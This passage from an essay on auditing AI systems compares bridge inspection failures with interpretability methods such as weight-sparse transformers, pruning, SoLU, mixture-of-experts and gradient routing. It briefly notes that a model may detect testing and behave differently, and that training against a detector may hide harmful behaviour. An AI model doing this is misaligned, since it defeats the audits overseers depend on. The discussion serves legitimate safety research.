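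The design firm knew how to calculate the stresses in such plates but had not done all the calculations. Neither its own reviewers nor the state and federal authorities noticed. The bridge stood for 40 years, during which the state added a thicker deck and heavier barriers. On the day of the collapse, a contractor had placed equipment, sand and gravel above the weakest joints. This material added about 3% to the weight of the bridge but accounted for 11% of the load in the diagonal member where the failure began. Even then, that member was only about 5% above its design load, and plates that met the specifications would have held.

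Inspectors had examined the bridge every year since 1971, twice as often as the rules required. But they rated bridges against their condition when new, so a plate that had always been too thin could pass. The state had also paid outside experts to study the risk of fatigue cracks, which had appeared in other Minnesota bridges, and had set aside $1.5 million for reinforcement, but fatigue cracks played no part in the collapse.

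Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that several gusset plates had visibly bowed before the collapse, some by almost an inch. A state engineer reportedly saw the bowing but thought it dated from construction, and no inspection report mentions it. The federal inspection manual and training courses contained very little about gusset plates. After the collapse, inspectors who now knew what to look for found distorted plates on the DeSoto bridge in St. Cloud, where they had probably gone unnoticed since 1957. The state closed that bridge in March 2008.

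A different kind of check might have prevented the I-35W bridge collapse, though more inspections of the same kind probably would not have. Engineers periodically recalculate how much load a bridge can carry, but the usual guidance for these load ratings left out gusset plates. The NTSB concluded that including them would have given engineers several chances to find the error.

### The unrepaired damage at Fern Hollow

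Inspectors reported serious damage to the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh for more than 16 years before it collapsed on 28 January 2022. The bridge fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four cars on it, and a fifth car drove off the end. Several people were injured, but nobody died.

The Fern Hollow Bridge was made of weathering steel, which normally forms a layer of rust that protects the metal beneath. The NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) explains that clogged drains sent water down the legs, where it collected with leaves and dirt and kept the layer from forming. In 2005 inspectors recorded a 2-by-4-inch hole in the southwest leg. By 2013 they had photographed one 11 inches square, and by 2021 a hole in the same place measured 12 inches square. The collapse began just below it, at a steel tie plate that had lost about 87.5% of its thickness.

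From 2007, inspectors repeatedly recommended repairing or reinforcing the legs. They classed this work as priority 2, to be done within 24 months, but the city never did it. Pennsylvania's tracking system produced reports only on priorities 0 and 1, so the state was unlikely to notice that the work hadn't been done. The damage grew slowly enough for damage tolerance to work, and annual inspections from 2014 gave the city plenty of warnings.

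The inspections were poor as well. The inspectors did not clean off the rust before measuring the steel, and their plans did not list the legs as fracture-critical. The engineer who signed one plan thought the legs were in compression, which was mostly true, but the tie plate was in tension. If the plan had listed the plate, the holes would probably have received priority 0, which requires action within seven days. Engineers had also calculated a weight limit of 26 tons from several wrong assumptions, including an asphalt thickness little more than half the real figure. Without these errors, the limit would have been below 3 tons, and the city would have had to close the bridge.

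Better measurements alone might not have changed the outcome, since the city was already ignoring clear recommendations. After the collapse, it spent more on inspecting and maintaining its bridges in one year than in the four years from 2018 to 2021. A duty to inspect needs to come with a duty to act on the findings, and the same applies to audits of AI systems.

### Where the comparison with neural networks holds and fails

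Bridge inspection works best when engineers know how the structure can fail and have drawings that show which parts matter. It also helps if the damage is visible and grows slowly, and if the structure does not react to the inspectors. Neural networks meet some of these conditions better than bridges do, but barely meet others.

Engineers learned many of the ways bridges fail from collapses, including those of the Silver Bridge and the I-35W bridge. A lesson from one steel bridge applies to thousands of others, because steel cracks and rusts in much the same way everywhere. AI researchers have also identified ways models fail, such as hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular prompt. It is less clear how well these lessons apply to newer models, because a more capable model may fail in ways no earlier model could.

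A neural network's developers know the value of every weight in it, which is a more exact record than any bridge owner has. Pittsburgh, for example, did not know how much asphalt lay on its own bridge. But the developers do not know what each part of the network is for. An engineer can use a bridge's drawings to work out the force on a gusset plate, calculate how thick the plate should be and compare that with the real plate. An auditor of a network has no intended design to compare the weights with.

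Designers can partly make up for the lack of an engineering drawing by assigning roles to components before training, for instance as specialised modules or named concepts. An auditor would still have to test whether each component plays its assigned role. The inspection plan for the Fern Hollow Bridge assigned the wrong role to the legs, and inspectors relied on that plan for years.

An auditor with full access to a neural network can read every weight and activation, and can take a copy apart without harming the original. The crack in the Silver Bridge, by contrast, was out of inspectors' reach. But inspectors know roughly what a crack looks like, whereas a harmful mechanism in a network has no standard appearance and may be spread across many neurons that also do other work.

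To measure how well auditors cope with this, researchers could adapt the Purdue trials by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it. But artificial flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. At Purdue, Campbell and colleagues cut the cracks at rivet holes with a machine and grew the others by loading the steel repeatedly. For a given length, inspectors were about 16 percentage points less likely to find the grown cracks than the cut ones. The two kinds were also in different places, so the method of making them may not explain the whole gap, but the result is still a reason to treat success with planted flaws cautiously.

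Engineers can use Paris' law to estimate how slowly a crack will grow, but auditors have no equivalent for estimating how long a flaw in a model will remain detectable before it causes harm. A released model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer updates them, but a fixed flaw can cause sudden harm when people use the model in a new way, much as the thin plates on the I-35W bridge held until the load on them became too great. Repeating the same tests every two years would not find such a flaw. An update can also change a large share of the weights at once, so earlier findings may no longer hold. Auditors therefore have more reason to inspect a model after each round of training, or when it gains access to new tools, than on fixed dates.

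Damage tolerance is a better fit for training itself. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds. By testing these copies often enough, they can catch an unwanted tendency early if it strengthens gradually, but not if it appears abruptly.

A crack grows at the same rate whether or not anyone inspects it, but a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Inspection can also change the model. If developers keep training a model until a detector stops raising alarms, they may remove the harmful behaviour or only the evidence that the detector relies on. The same can happen with a model's written reasoning. When a bridge owner repairs cracks and inspectors then find fewer of them, the bridge is probably safer. A similar fall in alarms from a model trained against its detector is much weaker evidence of safety, so an auditor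 needs at least one other check that the developers have not used in training.

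## Networks with most connections removed

Designers can make a neural network easier to inspect by training it to have very few connections, an approach known as weight sparsity. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero, and could then draw some of the models' circuits in full. These models need far more computing than equally capable ordinary models. Later work found that the method for isolating circuits can misrepresent how a sparse model works.

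### Large weights with no useful function

In an ordinary, or dense, network, some of the largest connections do nothing useful. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson found an example in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, which they trained for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They multiplied its matrices together to calculate how strongly each component directly raises or lowers each of the others, and they call these figures virtual weights. To finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output raises "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because other contributions outweigh this one.

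The link from "IN" to "utions" is an interference weight, a connection between interpretable components that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. It is a side effect of superposition. The model has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 channels (the numbers that make up the vector), so the tokens' directions overlap. Strengthening a useful link therefore also changes useless ones.

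Deleting the interference weights afterwards helps only a little. Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of virtual weights that had the least effect on the output, and the loss rose by just 0.01. But that left roughly 99 million of the about 331 million virtual weights, in a model with 2.9 million original weights. Nearly half of the virtual weights they sampled lowered the loss on average, if only slightly. They estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provide 99%. They suspect that a much sparser description would require a better way of dividing the model into components.

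### How weight-sparse training works

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections in transformers during training. They used models similar to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained them on Python code.

Each model starts with all its connections. After every update, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. The algorithm is designed to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with too few connections tend to stop working.

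Limiting the number of nonzero weights, or connections, discourages superposition, because spreading a concept over many channels uses up scarce connections. Designers can still add neurons without adding connections. When Gao and colleagues widened a model this way, its predictions and interpretability both improved. With the width fixed, removing more connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse.

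The researchers kept one table dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. What the table does is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, which limits how many parts are active at once rather than how many are connected.

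### Finding the circuit for one task

To measure how easy the models were to interpret, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks. In each, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to tell from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a procedure called pruning searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. The parts it can remove, called nodes, are individual neurons and the individual channels that attention heads and MLPs read from or write to. Each node gets an on-off switch. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise

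task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The nonzero weights that connect the surviving nodes are the circuit's edges, and the researchers used the number of edges as their measure of size.

The sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary by this test, although the choice of test matters a great deal.

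### Closing strings and counting brackets

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
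2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative value that of a single mark.

The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. A complete account of these parts would have to explain the other 32. Still, Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough for a person to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. That would help auditors, who often do not know which behaviours to look for.

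Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far. A second head compares the average to a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average is higher.

An average is an unreliable substitute for a count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit's output is correct. After twenty tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.1, so the circuit closes one bracket when it should close two.

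Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then produced it in the unpruned model by making nested lists longer. They also predicted the reverse error. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list, the model closed two brackets instead of one. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models may use a similar method.

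These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because they concern new inputs and the researchers checked them on the whole model. But the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, each for about a day, and chose them because they looked simple. In the bracket circuit, the main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task. In harder tasks, many nodes still mix several concepts, though less than in dense models.

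### Why sparse models cost so much

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. If the nonzero weights are scattered, nearly every number in a block is zero, so most of the chip's multiplications are wasted on zeros.

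A GPU also has general-purpose units that can skip the zeros, but they are much slower than the tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100 they perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Skipping zeros therefore cannot be faster unless fewer than about 1 in 16 weights are nonzero, and Gao and colleagues found that in practice it was faster only below 1 in 100. Tensor cores can use a regular pattern of two zeros in every four weights, but this at most doubles their speed.

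A chip designed for sparse networks would narrow the efficiency gap with dense networks but not close it. It would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, and that wiring would take up space that a chip for dense networks can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered connections can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

Training adds further overhead because the algorithm calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero, to decide which to keep, and stores running averages for all of them. The researchers think they can reduce this overhead. Some software already benefits from scattered zeros in activations. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a two-billion-parameter model ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% more efficiently. These savings are useful for a dense network but very small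 compared with a hundredfold loss of efficiency.

The largest models that have stayed interpretable have tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described going beyond that size as a challenge. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a model with 20 million nonzero weights has 20 billion weights in total, and the training method has to process all of them. Many neurons also stop working during training. Training on more text, the usual way to improve a model's predictions, generally makes its circuits larger and so harder to interpret.

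Even if sparse models took little compute to train, highly capable ones might be hard to understand. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 forum post, which shares the paper's title, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's goals and principles, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper acknowledges that complex behaviours would produce very large circuits, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. Gao writes that developers will probably never be able to train the most advanced models this way. The team hopes instead for a fully interpretable model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Such a model could help researchers learn what to look for in larger ones.

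### When pruning invents a circuit

In February 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication using models trained on short, simple stories. The main result mostly held. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models did.

But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsensical task. In the real task, the model has to continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran home" with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the altered version, the correct answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, while the real task needed about 10. Because pruning selects which of thousands of nodes to delete, it can assemble a mechanism that the full model does not use.

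Circuits for real tasks could also misrepresent the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head paid equal attention to every word, and the answer was right only because the remaining nodes responded to names and almost nothing else. Some nodes responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the circuit.

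The clearest test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", which should continue with "him". The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model could not have been relying on the second rule, because it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of these gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, so an auditor relying on one of them would have predicted the opposite of what the model does in those cases.

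The replication's author concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. The author later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

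*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the OpenAI side, counts the original work as progress towards "rigorously-faithful circuits". But the original paper acknowledges that its circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers replace the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other real inputs, not just with averages. The replication supports this caveat but does not undermine the bracket predictions, which the OpenAI researchers confirmed on the unpruned model.

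Part of the problem is the rescaling step in a transformer, which keeps the residual stream at a standard size. Deleting most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a few weak signals can look decisive. In the replication, fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. They predicted the larger model's behaviour better but the smaller model's behaviour worse, so this change is not enough on its own.

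Zhang (2026) combined three precautions in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of image classifiers. The method limits how much the rescaling can amplify the remaining signals. It trains each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct answers. It compares circuits from different models only after trimming them to match their own models equally well.

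With these precautions, Zhang found that removing 70% or 90% of a finished classifier's weights did not reduce the number of nodes in its circuits. The circuits had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% and 9 times fewer at 90%, but only because weights had been removed throughout the model. Gao and colleagues counted edges, so part of their 16-fold reduction could have the same cause. The replication counted nodes and still mostly found smaller circuits, which suggests that sparse training does more than remove connections. Its circuits were not reliably faithful, however, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

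### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave the model whole and study a single weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and find the passages in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

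To score a rule, the researchers switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If deleting a weight raises the loss by 10 units, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 2, recovery is 80%. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75%, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that covers all of it wouldn't explain what the weight does.

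The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on new text. The last column of the table shows results for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average score across ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| The replication's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
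| The replication's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. In that pair, weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to pass the strictest test. The ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, though the percentages varied by up to 30 points.

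Some of the rules are more specific than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

About 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still failed the strictest test. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express, because the rules were mostly based on one or two neighbouring words and could not describe an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". A rule also predicts only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Deleting one weight at a time can also miss connections that can compensate for each other.

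### Sparse stand-ins for dense models

Most models that auditors will have to examine are dense, and rebuilding a large one with sparse weights would cost too much. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing models. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a small sparse model to imitate a dense one. They connected the two models with learned maps called bridges.

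There is a bridge before each attention block and each MLP. One half, the encoder, converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half, the decoder, converts them back. Training the sparse model and its bridges minimises four losses together:

- the sparse model's ordinary error in predicting the next token
- the error in converting activations, in both directions
- the difference from the dense model's output when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one
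- the same difference when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one

The last two losses are meant to make the models work alike at every stage, not only at the output. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense blocks. The researchers trained on only the mixtures with a single switch between the two.

They then tested whether a concept in the sparse model had the same effect in the dense one. They found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and calculated how its value differs between single and double marks. The bridge converted this difference into a change to the dense model's activations. On a string that opened with a double mark, the change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single one. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less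 well.

These experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The sparse model is inspectable by construction, but for the dense model it is a post-hoc tool, like a probe. Anything the bridges fail to convert stays hidden from the auditor. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

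*Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes another kind of stand-in for a dense model, whose features each depend on only a few earlier ones. The method in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the dense model itself further so that its attention uses fewer connections. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits shared only about 40 to 50% of their structure with the originals. That difference is acceptable if developers deploy the sparser model, but an auditor can't use it to explain the original model.

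Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work directly on the finished weights. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over typical inputs h, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Between A and B is a row of new units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units off one by one to find circuits.

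The conversion covered all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2. The small errors together raised the loss to 3.90, and further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the model trained from scratch used 2.88 billion.

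The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuits found in the sparse-trained model barely harmed its performance or even improved it, so they were not necessary for those tasks. This comparison does not settle whether sparse training is worthwhile, because only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a 27-billion-parameter model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

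Companies already remove weights from finished models to make them cheaper to run, and this pruning can make an earlier audit out of date. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed parts of GPT-2 and examined a well-understood circuit that works out which of two people a sentence refers to. Removing the 30% of MLP neurons that ranked lowest by magnitude left all 26 of the circuit's attention heads in place. But the heads that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7%, far worse than guessing. This version still looked less damaged than one with randomly chosen attention heads removed, as measured by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. An auditor who checked only that the heads were still there, or that the model still predicted text fairly well, could have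 missed the reversal.

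## Specialised neurons and modules

Sparse training limits how many parts can contribute to a task. Other designs try to give each part a single job, so that an auditor can tell what a neuron or module is doing when it becomes active. Most of these designs assume that ordinary training leaves neurons with mixed roles. Research published in late 2026 suggests that this happens much less often than researchers had believed.

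### Softmax linear units

An early attempt came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, argued that many architectures might predict text about equally well while differing greatly in how easy they are to reverse-engineer, so designers could choose the easier ones. They replaced the usual activation function in each MLP with

SoLU(u) = u ⊙ softmax(u)

Here u is the list of sums that the layer's neurons have computed, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to one, with the share of neuron i equal to exp(uᵢ) divided by the total of exp(uⱼ) over all the neurons. A neuron keeps most of its value only if it is well ahead of its neighbours. With three neurons, the function works like this:

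| Sums u | Shares, softmax(u) | Output, SoLU(u) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (0.91, 0.05, 0.05) | (2.73, 0, 0) |
| (3, 1, 0) | (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) | (2.53, 0.11, 0) |
| (3, 3, 0) | (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | (1.46, 1.46, 0) |

A concept with its own neuron keeps almost all its strength, while a concept spread over two neurons loses about half. A weak signal nearly disappears beside a strong one, which goes from 3 times its size to 22 times. This creates pressure during training to give an important concept its own neuron.

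In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. But the new function made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater in larger models. Superposition would explain this penalty, because a network that can't overlap its concepts can represent fewer of them.

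The researchers removed the penalty by adding a layer normalisation step after the function. Leaving aside some learned adjustments, this step subtracts the list's average from each number and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. It turns the mixed signal (1.46, 1.46, 0) into (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). The original sums, (3, 3, 0), would have produced the same list, so the rest of the network receives the mixed signal as if nothing had suppressed it.

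Elhage and colleagues showed that part of this result is general. The total in the softmax formula, which makes the neurons compete, cancels out during normalisation. The layer then behaves as if each neuron had separately multiplied its sum by the exponential of that sum. Weak signals still shrink beside strong ones, so some pressure towards single-purpose neurons remains. But they read the activations before normalisation, where a mixed concept can look negligible even though normalisation then amplifies it. They acknowledged that the design might make some concepts readable while hiding others more deeply. Anthropic's researchers later found counterexamples that persuaded them that sparse architectures were not enough to prevent polysemanticity, and they turned to sparse autoencoders.

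### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large language models already consist partly of separate modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token's vector h to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Developers use this design mainly because the experts that the router passes over need no computation. It also gives auditors an exact record of which modules handled each token. Gao and colleagues count this traceable route as a form of intrinsic interpretability, while noting that routing makes training more complicated.

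The record is less informative if nobody knows what the experts do, and nothing in ordinary training makes them match human categories. The router learns whatever division of work lowers the prediction loss. Developers also usually penalise uneven workloads, because idle experts waste hardware. If half the training text were about biology, a single biology expert would be overloaded, and the penalty would push the router to divide that text among several experts. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for specialisation by topic in a model with eight experts per layer and found no obvious pattern. Biology and philosophy papers went to much the same experts. The router seemed to respond more to syntax, such as indentation in code.

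Some researchers have therefore tried to choose the categories themselves. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave a model four kinds of expert, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first trained the experts on a small set of examples sorted by type, then trained the whole model. Removing the logic experts made the model worse at mathematics, which is some evidence that the label is accurate. But an expert's role can change once training on the sorted examples ends.

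*Monet*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024), uses very small experts without predefined roles. Each layer has 262,144 of them, which would normally require an enormous number of weights. To reduce that number, the researchers build each expert by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. Many of the experts handle a narrow subject, and the researchers could remove knowledge of a chosen field with little effect on others. Although the modules are part of the design, the researchers had to work out what each expert did after training.

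Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are, because a neuron that receives only verbs will look like a verb detector whatever it computes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons inside experts responded most strongly to very few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. An auditor can still use the router's sorting, but should test the neurons separately.

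A model can also divide its work by word meaning. Gao and colleagues describe the Backpack language model, which gives every word several fixed "sense vectors", each intended to capture one of its meanings. The model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. An auditor can therefore see exactly how much each sense contributed, and a developer can edit a sense and know that the edit applies everywhere. But a transformer computes the weights, and that computation is as hard to interpret as in any other transformer. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose connections each apply a curve that a person can plot, are more transparent still, but they tend to train unstably and to perform worse than ordinary networks at larger sizes.

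### Sparse attention

Attention heads also need inspection, because they determine which earlier words influence the current one. A head normally gives some weight to every earlier position, so in a 100-token passage it has 5,050 connections, counting each position's connection to itself. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which makes about 727,000 connections. Most carry very little, but an auditor can't tell in advance which ones matter.

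*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a switch to each connection in a finished model, then trains the model further to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping its loss at the original level. The researchers found that well under 1% of the connections were enough. In the GPT-2 example, keeping 0.5% would leave about 3,600 connections. Circuits for particular tasks also shrank, with up to 100 times fewer edges between their components.

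The change also simplified attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how a model produced an output. The points are usually features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained post hoc to imitate an MLP, and the lines show how strongly one feature influenced another. When two features belong to different words, attention must have carried the influence between them. In an ordinary model, that influence may be split among dozens of heads. With sparse attention, only a few heads carry it, so researchers can identify them and study what they do.

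This method barely changes the loss, so it makes a model easier to inspect with less harm to performance than many alternatives. But the graphs still depend on the transcoder's approximation of the MLPs, and a short list of a head's connections does not show why the head has them.

### Gradient routing

Auditors sometimes care less about reading every part than about knowing where one dangerous capability is. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to decide this before training, in *Gradient Routing*. Normally, every training example can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer reserves some of the network for a chosen subject and controls which examples can change which parts. In its simplest form, the update for an example x is

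θ ← θ − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

where θ stands for the weights, η is the size of the step, and ∇L(x) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would raise the loss. The mask m(x) is a list of numbers chosen by the developer. Where it is zero, the example leaves the weight alone. For a virology text, the mask might be one for the reserved weights and zero for all others. The model still uses its whole network to make predictions, but what it learns from that text goes into the reserved part, which the developer can later examine or delete.

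The researchers first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second. A decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. In a language model, they routed the word "California" to a single channel of the residual stream. Increasing that channel's value made the model more likely to write "California" and the names of other American places, although the researchers had routed only the one word.

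They then used the method to remove knowledge from a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed stories about forests to them, deleted them after training and briefly trained the rest of the model to repair the damage. To check that the knowledge had gone, they retrained the model on a few forest stories and measured how quickly it recovered. They also trained a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, on ordinary web text and routed 20 words related to virology to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss on virology texts by much more than its loss on other texts. Finally, they trained an agent in a simple grid world, placing a desired and an undesired behaviour in different modules so that they could switch off the undesired one.

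#### Coping with mislabelled data

The usual alternative is to filter dangerous text out of the training data. No filter catches everything, and a capable model may learn a lot from what gets through. Gradient routing can work better because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned a subject from labelled text, they also respond to unlabelled text about it. The model already predicts that text fairly well, so the other weights have less to learn from it.

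A highly simplified example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's knowledge of a subject is a + b, where a is in the general weights and b is in the reserved ones, and learning stops when the sum reaches 1. Labelled examples raise only b, while unlabelled examples raise both equally. If 90 of every 100 relevant examples are labelled, b receives 100 increases for every 10 that a receives. Training ends with a at about 0.09 and b at about 0.91, so deleting the reserved weights leaves about 9% of the knowledge. If only half of the examples were labelled, a third would remain. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled examples, the general weights could eventually have learned the whole subject from the rest. Knowledge in a real network does not add up this neatly, but routing also removed knowledge more robustly than filtering in the forest experiment when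 the researchers had labelled only some of the stories.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version of gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed one language from models trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a realistic test of labelling errors because facts about biology also appear in articles on medicine and chemistry. When some labels were wrong, the refined method gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than either filtering or the original method. The loss in general ability was equivalent to training with a few per cent less compute. Relearning biology took seven times as many training steps as after RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

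These models were small by current standards, and biology on Wikipedia is only a stand-in for dangerous expertise. Developers must also choose the subject before training, so the method does not protect against a capability that nobody foresaw. Deleting knowledge does not stop a user from supplying it in a prompt. Skills that much ordinary work depends on may also be harder to separate. Finding errors in code, for example, is useful to both attackers and defenders.

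### How readable ordinary neurons are

The case for redesigning neurons weakened in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples of tangled neurons. He had helped to produce some of those examples, including a circuit in which an image model seemed to store the concept of a car among unrelated dog neurons. He points out that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out as a car, so the model was not storing the concept there.

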